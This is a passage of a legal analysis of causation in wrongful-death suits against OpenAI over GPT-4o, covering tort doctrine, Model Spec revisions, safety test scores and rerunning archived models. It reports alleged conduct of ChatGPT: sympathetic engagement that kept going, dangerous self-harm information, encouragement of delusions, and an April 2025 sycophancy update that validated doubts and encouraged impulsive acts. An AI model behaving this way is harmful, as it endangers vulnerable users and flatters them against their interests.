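In an ordinary negligence claim, the minimum amount of testing is the better comparison, and a judge will probably use it. A family can argue by analogy to Tobriner's reasoning that a lab that completed neither the full plan nor the minimum should not benefit from being compared with the minimum. But Tobriner was interpreting a statute that made lifeguards the main requirement and the sign a substitute, and no statute makes 12 weeks of testing the main requirement for a chatbot.

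The family could try to raise that number by challenging the lab's estimates. If jurors ignore the business that would merely have moved to a rival, reasonable testing lasts ten weeks instead of four. The probability that nine more weeks of testing would have found the danger is 0.78. Even then, the probability that longer testing would have prevented the death is only 0.39, or 0.49 with the presumption that the lab would have acted on the finding.

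### Presuming that the lab would have acted

That presumption is justified because a lab should not escape liability for careless testing by claiming that it would have carelessly ignored the results. *Self-Proving Causation* (Abraham, 2013) explains a related tort rule for warnings. In prescription drug cases, some courts presume that a patient would have heeded a proper warning unless the company shows otherwise. Without that presumption, a company could often defeat a claim because nobody can know what the patient would have done.

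A court that extended the idea to labs would probably presume only that the lab would have responded reasonably, and a reasonable response does not always remove the risk completely. A careful lab might add a crisis message, restrict the model to adults, or release it with a small remaining risk. The defense could then accept the presumption and argue that a reasonable response would not have saved this person.

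Even with the presumption, 0.53 is barely above the 0.5 the family needs. If the chance of survival is 0.65 instead of 0.7, the total drops to 0.49 and the family loses. Even 0.53 might not be enough for a verdict, because courts treat bare statistics inconsistently. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* describes how they refuse to base liability on such statistics in a number of settings but accept them in cases about toxic substances. A family should not count on the more generous treatment. It needs evidence about the person who died, such as earlier conversations in which a cautious reply led them to seek help.

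### Whether the lab was ignorant or knew

The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o too little to see how the model behaved in long conversations, but also that executives "knew these emotional attachment features would endanger minors" without guardrails and launched it anyway.

The proof of causation depends on whether the lab knew of the flaw. If it did not, the precaution it failed to take was more testing, and the family must prove all four links. If it did, the precaution was to fix the model or hold it back, so the missing weeks of testing no longer matter and only the last two links remain in doubt. On the hypothetical figures, the probabilities of those two links multiply to 0.63, which is enough for the family to win.

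Evidence that executives ignored a known danger weakens the argument that longer testing would have prevented the death, because jurors may doubt that another test report would have changed their minds. If jurors put the chance that the lab would have acted at 0.3 instead of 0.8, the probability that 11 more weeks of testing would have prevented the death falls from 0.42 to 0.16. Several of the Raines' allegations could raise this doubt. They allege that OpenAI kept its design after researchers, journalists and clinicians warned it about emotional dependency, and that it did not restore the old refusal rule even after the family sued.

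OpenAI would find it embarrassing to tell jurors that, on the plaintiffs' own account, the company would have ignored the results of longer testing. Its lawyers could more comfortably present the point to a judge before trial, as a gap in the family's evidence. A presumption that the lab would have acted on the results would fill that gap, so it would help the Raines more than the arithmetic alone suggests.

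OpenAI's best evidence that it prepared responsibly also helps the family prove causation. If company leaders agreed to the preparedness team's fallback plan, OpenAI was willing to act on what its tests found, at least for catastrophic risks.

The test logs from spring 2024 should show which claim is right. Failures in long conversations would support the claim that the lab knew about the problem, and the family could then use the short schedule mainly as evidence of motive. If the logs contain no long conversations about self-harm, the family must rely on the claim that the lab didn't know, and must prove all four links. The hardest case for both sides is one in which a tester suspected the problem and managers refused to let anyone look, because nobody knows what the test would have shown or what the managers would have done with the results.

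### The substantial factor test

California juries decide cause in fact by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The test comes from a case brought by the parents of Damechie Mitchell, a 12-year-old who could not swim and drowned in 1985 on an outing with a friend's family. The trial judge told jurors to look for a "proximate cause", without which the death would not have happened. The jury found that the hosts were negligent but that their negligence did not cause his death.

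In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), Chief Justice Lucas held that the "proximate cause" instruction could mislead jurors into looking for whatever came closest to the death in time or place. In one study, 23 percent of people misunderstood the term, and some thought it meant an "approximate" or "estimated" cause. The court required the "substantial factor" wording instead and upheld the reversal of the verdict.

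The new wording helps a family when jurors might otherwise blame only the last event before the death, but it does not lower the required probability. Lucas wrote that the substantial factor test "subsumes" the older one and usually leads to the same result. The current instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2003), defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. Under an optional sentence, which OpenAI will surely request, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

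The two legal tests for causation can give different results when two causes operate together and either would have been enough to cause the death. A family might use this exception if OpenAI argued that the user's illness alone would have led to the death. Jurors could accept that and still find that the chatbot's replies were an independent and sufficient cause. But the exception doesn't help the family show that skipping a safety test caused the death, because a skipped test could not kill somebody by itself. It matters only if running the test would have changed the outcome.

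The asbestos case *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997) is more useful to plaintiffs. Charles Rutherford worked at the Mare Island shipyard for 40 years, breathed dust from several companies' products, and died of lung cancer in 1988. He had also smoked about a pack of cigarettes a day for at least 30 years. Because nobody could tell whose fibers had started the cancer, Justice Baxter held that his family needed to show only that exposure to the defendant's product was, "in reasonable medical probability", a substantial factor in contributing to his risk of cancer.

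A jury had already found that asbestos caused Rutherford's cancer, and experts on both sides agreed that every occupational exposure added to the risk. It was still uncertain which supplier's dust had caused the cancer. The families suing OpenAI would like to argue that compressed testing contributed to their relatives' risk in the same way, but nobody has yet shown that the missing tests would have made any difference.

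*Rutherford* fits better at an earlier stage, when the family is proving that the chatbot contributed to the death at all. The Rutherfords did not have to identify which asbestos fiber caused the cancer. The family likewise should not have to identify which reply was decisive, since the person may have exchanged thousands of messages with the chatbot over many months.

A defendant that contributed little to a death can also owe little. The jury in *Rutherford* assigned Owens-Illinois 1.2 percent of the fault. California makes each defendant pay only its own share of noneconomic losses, such as lost companionship. The company owed $2,160 of the $280,000 the jury set for noneconomic losses, but it owed $177,047 for economic losses. The parents of a teenager usually lose little financial support, so most of their claim would be for noneconomic losses.

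### Inferring causation from increased risk

*Zuchowicz* gives the families a more direct way to prove causation. The court upheld an award of $1,034,286 even though too few people had taken such a large dose of Danocrine for researchers to study its effects, and no one had previously linked the drug to the disease. Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court or jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The defendant can then offer evidence to rebut that inference.

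Regulators approve a drug only at doses that companies have tested extensively, because higher doses tend to bring more side effects, including unknown ones. A family can similarly argue that if a lab tested its model only on single questions but sold it for conversations lasting months, the user received something like an untested dose. Careful labs test long conversations to protect vulnerable users from this kind of harm.

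The decision may matter most to the estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams, who died in Connecticut, because Calabresi, though a federal judge, was applying Connecticut law. The other families can cite it too, since he credited California's Chief Justice Traynor with helping to develop the rule, but it does not bind a California judge.

Abraham, who doubts that *Zuchowicz* had enough evidence behind it, explains the limits of the inference. He traces the rule to an 1885 Louisiana case in which a passenger hurrying to a delayed train at two in the morning fell on unlit stairs. The court allowed the inference because the railroad's negligence "greatly multiplies the chances of accident". Much negligence does not greatly raise the chance of the particular accident that happened. Speeding, for example, is careless because it might cause many different accidents, so it is weak evidence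 about any one of them. Other conduct barely raises the probability of harm and is careless only because the possible harm is so serious.

Shortened testing creates two problems for proving causation. It increases many risks at once, from bad medical advice to help with weapons. And under the Hand formula, a lab can be negligent for skipping a test that had only a modest chance of catching a problem, since the model will reach millions of people.

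If a breach multiplies the risk of death by R, then one of every R deaths would have happened anyway. The chance that the breach caused a particular death is therefore (R − 1)/R, which exceeds one half only when R is more than 2. Skipping the three weeks multiplied the hypothetical user's risk by about 1.25, and skipping all 11 multiplied it by about 1.7, or 2.1 if the law presumes that the lab would have acted. These increases are all much smaller than the increase in the risk of a fall from turning off the lights on a staircase.

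The inference that shortened testing caused the death is also weaker if the lab did some of the testing. In *Fedorczyk v. Caribbean Cruise Lines* (1996), a passenger slipped in a bathtub that had too few nonslip strips, and she lost because she could not show that she had been standing on a bare patch. Abraham considers it a close case and thinks she might have won if the tub had had no strips at all. OpenAI will say that it did plenty of testing, including with more than 100 outside testers. A family has a much stronger case if it can show that OpenAI ran no long-conversation tests on self-harm or delusion than if it argues only that OpenAI should have run more.

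The defendant can also change the group with which jurors compare the victim. In *Williams v. Utica College* (2006), someone attacked a student in a dormitory with poor security. The evidence showed that residents had committed several earlier assaults there, so better locks might have made no difference. Calabresi himself wrote the opinion rejecting her claim. OpenAI can use a user's history in a similar way. The Raines' own complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. His parents want jurors to compare him with teenagers who talk to an undertested chatbot, but OpenAI will prefer a comparison with teenagers who have had suicidal thoughts for years.

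### Shifting the burden of proof

*Haft* goes further than *Zuchowicz* because it moves the burden of proof. No one saw the Hafts drown. A lifeguard would have been the best witness as well as a rescuer, and the motel had failed to provide one. Tobriner held that the owners should not benefit from a lack of evidence that their own negligence had foreseeably caused. Once the family had shown that a competent lifeguard would probably have saved the two, the owners had to prove that their failure did not cause the deaths.

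The parallel with testing is attractive because a safety test protects users and also records how the model behaved. A lab that skips the test deprives a bereaved family of the record it needs, as the lab could easily have foreseen.

OpenAI can distinguish *Haft* on two grounds. The facts there had to "strongly suggest" that a lifeguard would have prevented the deaths, and a total of 0.20 or 0.42 does not meet that standard. The motel had also broken a statute written to prevent drownings. OpenAI can cite *Rutherford* too, where Baxter called shifting the burden on causation "a fundamental departure" from ordinary principles and required a showing that it was necessary. He refused to shift the burden in asbestos cases because those plaintiffs could prove their cases without that shift.

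The family will find it hard to show necessity if OpenAI still has the model. An expert could run the missing test on a preserved copy, whereas nobody could test what a lifeguard would have done in 1961. The family's argument becomes much stronger if OpenAI deleted or overwrote that version of the model.

Even a successful argument for shifting the burden of proof should shift it only on the question of what the missing test would have revealed. Skipping the test did not destroy any evidence about whether the person would have survived, and the chat logs record far more of the person's last months than anyone knew about the Hafts' last half hour. If the hypothetical lab could not rebut the first link, that link would count as certain and the total would be 0.504, so the family would win by less than half a percentage point over the required 0.5.

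### Loss of chance

A court could instead award the family damages for the chance of survival that the lab took away. This doctrine developed in medical cases. Simons, in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, gives the example of a doctor whose late diagnosis raises a patient's risk of dying from 30 to 45 percent. Of every 45 such patients who die, 15 would have lived with a prompt diagnosis. The chance that the delay caused any one of these deaths is only one in three, so all 45 families lose under the ordinary rule. Simons asks whether a court that compensates them is creating a new tort, recognizing a new kind of injury or changing the rule on causation.

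In its usual form, the loss-of-chance doctrine reduces damages in proportion to the lost chance. If a family's losses came to $5 million and careful testing would have had a 20 percent chance of preventing the death, the lab would owe $1 million. Across 100 similar deaths, the lab would pay roughly the full losses from the 20 that its carelessness caused. Under the ordinary rule, which requires proof that careful testing would more likely than not have prevented the death, the lab would pay for none of the 100 deaths if the chance were 20 percent and for all of them if it were 53 percent.

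The plaintiff lost in the case with the closest facts. Calvin Grant was 12 when he received five units of blood during heart surgery in July 1982, and one of the donors had hepatitis C. No direct test for the virus existed then. Grant argued that the Red Cross should have measured a liver enzyme called ALT, which is often high in infected donors. But he conceded that this test would have caught at most 40 percent of infected blood, and the Red Cross put the figure at about 30 percent.

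In *Grant v. American National Red Cross*, Judge Farrell (2000) assumed that the failure to test was negligent but still affirmed judgment for the Red Cross. The test would probably have missed the infected donor, so the failure to test probably did not cause Grant's infection. He declined to apply the loss-of-chance doctrine because courts had mostly limited it to patients whose doctors failed to treat an existing condition, and Grant had caught a new disease from blood the Red Cross supplied.

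A chatbot user who was already suicidal resembles the patient with an untreated condition, while one who became delusional only through the chatbot resembles Grant. But OpenAI was not either user's doctor, and Farrell also relied on that difference.

California law is unlikely to help plaintiffs. Farrell lists the state among the majority that reject the doctrine, because a state appeals court in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991) declined to adopt "a more lenient standard of causation" even for medical negligence. Farrell also lists Texas, where Zane Shamblin died. Washington, West Virginia and Pennsylvania have been more generous to plaintiffs, but none of the deaths in the OpenAI cases described so far happened there.

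### Making ignorance costly

Under these rules, if shorter testing usually accounts for 20 or 40 percent of a risk, families will lose on causation every time, even though the practice kills some people. Abraham discusses this as the "recurring miss", a term from the law professor Saul Levmore. Tort law then gives a company no reason to test more carefully, because it can expect never to pay damages.

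Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) argued that the law rewards companies for not researching whether their products are toxic. At the time, more than 80 percent of the chemicals on the market had no toxicity research. Victims had to prove scientifically that a chemical caused their disease, but usually only the manufacturer was in a good position to do the research. A manufacturer that did none could generally avoid liability, while any research it did might give plaintiffs their best evidence.

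GPT-4o's lower score on long conversations is an example. The Raines can quote it only because OpenAI ran the comparison and published the result.

Margaret Berger, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, made the radical proposal to drop the requirement that plaintiffs prove general causation, meaning that a product can cause the kind of harm in question. Under her proposal, the company's wrong would be failing to investigate the risks and tell people about them.

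Wagner distinguishes preventable uncertainty, which a company could have resolved with a reasonable amount of research, from questions that no practical experiment could answer. Testing whether a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, for example, would take six million rodents. On this reasoning, the lab should bear the uncertainty about the first of the four links, because it could have learned what a long-conversation test would find by running one in May 2024. It should not bear the uncertainty about the fourth, because no amount of testing could have settled whether a particular person would have survived.

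Wagner's later paper, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), goes further and argues that liability rules should require companies to investigate what they have chosen not to know about widespread harms. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court can make a defendant pay for the missing research. In a chatbot case, the lab could have to pay independent experts to run the skipped tests on a preserved copy of the model and publish the results. The family would get evidence on the first link, and the lab would not have to pay for a death it may not have caused.

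*Daubert and Its Discontents* (Allen and Nafisi, 2010), a direct reply to Berger, argues against these proposals that legal rights mean little unless courts find the facts accurately. It contends that rules eliminating the causation requirement change who wins without making the results more accurate, and often hurt the people they are meant to help. *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* defends the standard most courts have settled on, which requires proof that a substance can cause the injury. *Cancel Causation*, a much more hostile blog post from Schachtman Law, accuses Berger of replacing causation with "normative feelings".

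The objection is especially strong for chatbots. Many of the roughly 1,500 people a week in Altman's estimate would have died whatever ChatGPT said, and some may have lived longer because they talked to it. If skipping a test were enough for liability, a lab could owe damages for all of those deaths. It might respond by making its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide with anyone.

Wagner's description of the incentives also fits chatbots less closely than chemicals. She wrote about diseases that appear decades after exposure and have many possible causes. She recognized that causation is easier to prove when harm follows quickly. In the OpenAI cases, the deaths came within months or a few years, and the company kept a record of what its product told each person.

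Judge Schulman cannot adopt either proposal under current California law. Berger's proposal is very close to one the state appeals court rejected in *Valentine*, the breast implant case. The state Supreme Court or the legislature would have to change the rule. A narrow change would be easiest to defend. If a lab refused a specific test that its own staff had requested, the lab would have to prove that the test would have found nothing. The family would still have to prove that the fix would have lasted and that the person would have lived.

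## Checking the causal claim against the model version the person used

The probabilities in the hypothetical lab's four-link chain are invented. In a real case, experts can estimate some of them by testing the model, but they first need to know which version to test. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Adam Raine used ChatGPT regularly from September 2024 to April 2025, so he probably talked to several versions, and perhaps never to the one OpenAI tested before launch.

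### What OpenAI changed before Adam Raine's death

Three versions of OpenAI's rules for its models are relevant: the first draft of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2024), the February 2025 revision (OpenAI, 2025), and the version dated April 11, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The dates of the main model updates are in the company's release notes, and the remaining dates are in its announcements about the memory feature.

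| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 29, 2024 | OpenAI gives memory to paying subscribers | OpenAI's memory announcements |
| May 8, 2024 | OpenAI publishes the first Model Spec | OpenAI |
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | *First Amended Complaint* |
| September 2024 | Free users get memory; Adam starts using ChatGPT regularly | OpenAI's memory announcements; *First Amended Complaint* |
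| November 20, 2024 | OpenAI updates GPT-4o | OpenAI's release notes |
| December 2024 | Adam tells ChatGPT that he has thought about suicide | *First Amended Complaint* |
| January 29, 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-4o | OpenAI's release notes |
| February 12, 2025 | OpenAI publishes a revised Model Spec | OpenAI |
| March 27, 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-4o | OpenAI's release notes |
| April 10, 2025 | OpenAI starts letting memory draw on all of a user's past chats | OpenAI's memory announcements |
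| April 11, 2025 | Adam dies; OpenAI dates another Model Spec the same day | *First Amended Complaint*; OpenAI |

The family alleges that OpenAI introduced memory through GPT-4o, but subscribers had the feature two weeks before the model launched. A careful lab would therefore have tested GPT-4o together with memory, a feature it already offered. Adam was a subscriber, so the wider version of memory might have reached him on his last night. OpenAI's account records should show whether it did.

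### When the refusal rule ended

In most of the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI ended its rule of outright refusal on May 8, 2024, but in their design-defect claim they write that OpenAI "removed that rule" in February 2025.

The date determines whether the testing claim is relevant to this alleged defect. If OpenAI dropped the rule five days before launch, testers with more time might have tried the new instructions and objected to them. If it dropped the rule nine months after launch, no amount of testing in spring 2024 could have caught the change. A February change could also have undone any fix that longer testing had produced, which would break the third link in the chain. But it would let the family compare Adam's chats from before and after the change. They could not make that comparison with a May 8 change, because he began using ChatGPT regularly about four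 months later.

His chats fit the May 2024 date better than the February 2025 one. The family says ChatGPT responded to his first mention of suicide in December 2024 with sympathy and kept talking, and that by January it was giving him dangerous information. If a strict refusal rule had been in force until February, it should have prevented both. The plaintiffs' press summary, *News Alert* (2025), describes separate removals in May and February, so the date in the design-defect claim is probably a drafting error, but OpenAI's lawyers will still quote it.

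OpenAI's account suggests there may have been no such rule to remove in 2024. OpenAI writes in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. The 2022 guidelines the family relies on required the model to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The family reads this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but a user who describes his own despair is not clearly asking for such content.

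The date on a Model Spec is also a poor guide to when a model began to follow it. In the May 2024 draft, OpenAI said it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts came from documents it had already used in training. In the February revision, OpenAI said its public models did not yet fully reflect the rules. The family needs the training records and hidden instructions for each version of GPT-4o to connect a change in the rules to a reply Adam received.

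The February revision took self-harm off the list of disallowed content, as the Raines say, but it kept a rule that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", at a level of authority that neither users nor app developers can override. An example under that rule shows the model refusing to give advice on suicide and referring the user to a crisis line. The instruction to "never change or quit the conversation" has a lower level of authority, so the prohibition, as written, takes priority over it.

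The family has a better argument from the examples of bad replies, which include one where the model says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject. Training a model to avoid such replies could teach it to keep talking, and a model does not necessarily apply a hierarchy of rules as a lawyer would. The family says OpenAI's motive was to increase engagement, while OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) gives the aims as customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom, with guardrails against real harm.

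The *News Alert* offers Adam's usage as evidence that the February change mattered. Self-harm language appeared in 1.6 percent of his chats in January, 11 percent in March and 17 percent in April, while his daily total rose from a few dozen to 300. But his condition was worsening over the same months and OpenAI updated the model twice, so the increase may have had other causes. The figures also don't match the complaint's count of flagged messages. Seventeen percent of 300 is about 51 a day, but the complaint says OpenAI's software flagged just over 20 messages a week in April. One count may come from a word search and the other from a classifier, a program that scores messages for risk.

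An expert would learn more by grading ChatGPT's replies to similar messages before and after February 12. The sample should come from the complete transcripts, because OpenAI says the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. If the January version gives the same harmful replies as the March version, the change in the Model Spec probably made little difference.

### The sycophancy update of late April 2025

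An April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company released the update from April 24 to 25. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday, April 27. It started restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

OpenAI thinks the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

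OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although the company also checked answers to questions about suicide and health.

The update came too late to affect Adam, but Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams died more than three months after it. Their estates should compare Soelberg's chats from the few days the update was live with his chats from before and after. If ChatGPT encouraged his delusions just as much in early April, the update is a poor explanation and the estates should blame the ordinary version of GPT-4o.

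Every GPT-4o plaintiff can cite the account's admission that OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model "for a while" before this update. The account's statement that people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much less a year earlier supports OpenAI's argument that it could not have foreseen these harms in May 2024.

The restored version may be the one Adam used in his last two weeks, since OpenAI's previous major update was on March 27. If so, the company still had a working copy of it after he died.

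### What the GPT-5 comparison measured

GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single-question self-harm tests and 73.5 percent on multi-turn ones. The Raines took these scores from the GPT-5 system card, published on August 7, 2025. OpenAI had published the same scores two days earlier in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download and explains both tests.

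The older test consists of fairly direct requests for forbidden content. OpenAI's recent models all scored so close to 100 percent that the test no longer distinguished between them, so the company built a harder one from realistic conversations, most of which run over many turns. In both tests, another AI model grades the replies, and the score is the share that do not break OpenAI's safety policy. The complaint therefore describes 73.5 percent somewhat inaccurately as a success rate for "identifying" self-harm requests.

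| Model | Older test: self-harm, both kinds | Newer test: requests for instructions | Newer test: expressions of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 91.0% | 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.9% | 89.3% |

The newer test is longer and harder, so the lower score does not by itself prove that long conversations weakened GPT-4o's safeguards. OpenAI expected every model to score lower on it. But the other three lost only 8.5 to 9.9 points on requests for instructions, while GPT-4o lost 26.5. The test's general difficulty probably doesn't explain the extra 17 or 18 points. The other three are newer models that reason step by step before they answer, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o did almost as well as o4-mini on expressions of intent.

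These scores suggest that OpenAI needed a different test much more than extra weeks of testing. It could have run the older test for another year and still recorded 100 percent. On the newer test, GPT-4o failed on instructions 26.5 percent of the time. If each conversation is independent, ten conversations have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.735^10) of including at least one failure. Running ten conversations takes an afternoon, though designing good ones takes longer.

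OpenAI can answer that it scored GPT-4o in August 2025, and that the launch version may have behaved differently. OpenAI explains in its card for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that it takes comparison scores from the latest version of each older model. If OpenAI adds that it learned to write realistic conversations only after the launch, the families can reply that ChatGPT had been public since November 2022, so the company already had plenty of long conversations to learn from.

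The company knew about the 73.5 percent result by August 2025, and the Raines themselves allege that two months later it had neither withdrawn GPT-4o nor restricted it for minors. That weakens the second link in the causal claim, that the lab would have acted on the finding. The Raines can argue, though, that delaying a launch is easier than withdrawing a model people already depend on.

GPT-5 provides better evidence that OpenAI acts on what it measures. After releasing the August 15 version of its default model, OpenAI created new tests of mental health emergencies and emotional reliance, and it published results from them in October 2025. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1, the August version scored 89.3 percent on expressions of self-harm intent but only 25.1 percent on the new mental health test. Once it had that test, OpenAI released a version on October 3, seven weeks after the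 August one, that scored 94.4 percent on it.

OpenAI describes the tests behind the 25.1 percent as close to a worst case. They often use very long chats that already contain bad replies from earlier models, so the figure does not mean that three quarters of distressed users received bad replies.

### Long conversations and outside studies

OpenAI said in an August 2025 statement that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then give an answer that breaks its rules "after many messages over a long period of time". The company added that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

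The families can use this statement against OpenAI as an admission. It supports their claim that the danger existed, but it doesn't include a failure rate or the model version. OpenAI says only that it learned of the problem "over time", so the families need records showing whether it knew before the launch.

Outside researchers have mostly tested short exchanges. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions clinicians had rated most dangerous, but they did not reliably distinguish among the lower levels of risk. This partly supports OpenAI, since refusal worked for the most obvious cases.

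*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o and other models as substitutes for therapists and found that they sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. This finding matters most to the Soelberg and Adams estates. The study cannot show how the March 2025 version of GPT-4o would respond after months of conversation with one user.

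OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that clinicians found 39 percent fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company also says the new model is more than 95 percent reliable in longer conversations. The comparison helps show that a safer model was possible by October 2025, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI could have built one in May 2024.

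### Rerunning an archived version

OpenAI never released GPT-4o for download, so the family's expert needs a copy from the company, or supervised access to one. The expert also needs different versions for different questions:

| Question | Version to run | What to give it |
|---|---|---|
| Would the missing test have found the danger? | The version OpenAI was about to launch in May 2024 | The test that OpenAI allegedly skipped |
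| Did the danger last until the death? | Each version the user talked to | The same test, then the user's own chats |
| Would a fix have changed the replies? | A corrected copy | The user's own chats |

A result from the March 2025 version does not by itself show whether longer launch testing would have found the fault. An update could have introduced the fault after launch, in which case no test in 2024 would have found it.

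The model can also answer the same message differently each time, because its word choice is partly random. A single safe reply therefore proves very little, and even a harmful one proves only that such a reply was possible, so the expert should repeat each conversation many times and report how often the model gives a dangerous reply. If the hypothetical lab's model gives one in 30 of 100 runs, the true rate is probably between 22 and 40 percent. If it gives none in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or 30,000 in a million such conversations.

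Even OpenAI has reported different scores for the same version of GPT-5. The August 15 version scored 80.5 percent on self-harm instructions in the October card and 85.8 percent in the GPT-5.1 card. The difference could come from chance, a changed set of conversations or a different grader. The expert should therefore choose the conversations, the number of runs and the grading rules before seeing any results, and have clinicians check a sample of the grades.

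Missing settings can distort a rerun more than randomness does. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery overnight by changing its hidden instructions, without retraining the model. Someone who reruns GPT-4o without its original instructions is therefore testing a different product. The expert also needs the user's stored memories and the classifiers that could block a reply. OpenAI shortened very long chats before the model processed them, so the expert must know which messages it dropped. If some settings no longer exist, the expert can try several plausible ones. A result that appears under all of them is much more convincing than one that depends on a guess.

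The expert can give a corrected model the user's chat up to a certain message and examine its next reply, but can't reconstruct the rest of the conversation, because the person would probably have responded differently to a better reply, and nobody knows how. The chat also still contains the old model's harmful replies, which may influence the corrected model and could make the fix look less effective than it would have been from the start.

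Simulated users avoid part of this problem because they respond to whatever the model writes. OpenAI began using them before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant and considers them more rigorous than fixed conversations. They are well suited to finding out what a skipped test would have shown, but much less useful for deciding whether Adam Raine would have lived, because another AI model is standing in for him.

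### How courts screen the experts

In California state court, the leading case on expert evidence is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small maker of dental implants sued the university over a failed clinical trial. Its expert compared the company with the largest firms in the industry and estimated lost profits of more than $1 billion at the high end. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this testimony. Judges must exclude an expert opinion that is speculative, rests on unsuitable material, or is not supported by the material it relies on. They may not exclude an opinion merely because they find the other side's expert more persuasive.

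An expert who tested a 2026 chatbot and assumed that GPT-4o had behaved the same way would be relying on the wrong version, a mistake similar to the one in *Sargon*. California judges also require an experiment's conditions to be substantially similar to those of the original event, which is another reason to recover the hidden instructions and memories. Small differences usually don't keep the result out of evidence, but they can affect how much weight jurors give it.

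OpenAI may also invoke *People v. Kelly* (1976), which requires a party relying on a new scientific technique to show that the relevant scientists generally accept it. The family can answer that AI companies, including OpenAI, routinely test models by running the same conversations on different versions. The family will have more trouble if its expert claims to reconstruct how a dead person would have responded.

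The Lyons case is in federal court, where judges assess expert testimony under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. They consider whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results and whether specialists accept it. Since December 2023, Rule 702 has expressly required the party offering the expert to show that the opinion is more likely than not reliable. Repeated runs help because they give the judge a measure of the uncertainty.

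Testimony about the fourth link, whether the person would have survived, is probably the most vulnerable to exclusion. A psychiatrist can explain how the person had reacted to earlier offers of help, but no archived model can provide the support needed for a claim that better replies would have given Adam a 70 percent chance of living.

### When later fixes are admissible

California's ban on using later safety measures to prove negligence applies only to measures taken after the event in question. The same fix can therefore be off limits in one family's case and usable in another's:

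| OpenAI's change | Raine, died April 11, 2025 | Soelberg and Adams, died August 5, 2025 | Habib, died April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 28, 2025: starts withdrawing the flattering update | After the death | Before the deaths | Before the death |
| October 3, 2025: improves GPT-5's replies to distressed users | After the death | After the deaths | Before the death |
| May 14, 2026: announces better recognition of risk that builds over time | After the death | After the deaths | After the death |

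OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the May 2026 change, which comes close to the safeguard that several families say was missing. None of the plaintiffs in the table can use the change to prove negligence, but if OpenAI told jurors that nobody could build such a safeguard, a family could offer the change as evidence that it was feasible.

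California's exception for strict liability claims comes from *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), in which the state Supreme Court let jurors hear that a manufacturer had switched to a stronger metal for a gearbox after an accident. The court reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just to keep evidence out of one trial. Federal Rule 407 is stricter because it also bars later safety measures as proof of a design defect or the need for a warning. Lyons could therefore lose evidence that First County Bank can use in state court, though both suits concern the events of the same afternoon.

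A company's analysis of what went wrong is separate from the repair, and federal courts have often admitted such analyses. Plaintiffs can argue that the factual parts of OpenAI's account of its model's sycophancy should be admitted too. The company's promises to test differently in future are closer to a later safety measure, so a judge may remove them before jurors see the document.

### Duties after release

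If the rerun tests show that a fault appeared after launch, or that testing in 2024 would have missed it, the family can sue over OpenAI's later conduct. A manufacturer has a continuing duty to warn, and under CACI No. 1223, California's jury instruction on recalls and retrofits, it can also be liable for failing to recall or repair a product when a reasonable manufacturer would have done so.

These duties fit chatbots well because the company keeps control of the product. A carmaker has to find thousands of owners and persuade them to visit a garage, whereas OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions for everybody in one night and replaced the model in about a day. That makes the burden of a temporary withdrawal fairly small under the Hand formula, although OpenAI can count the harm to users who found the model helpful toward that burden.

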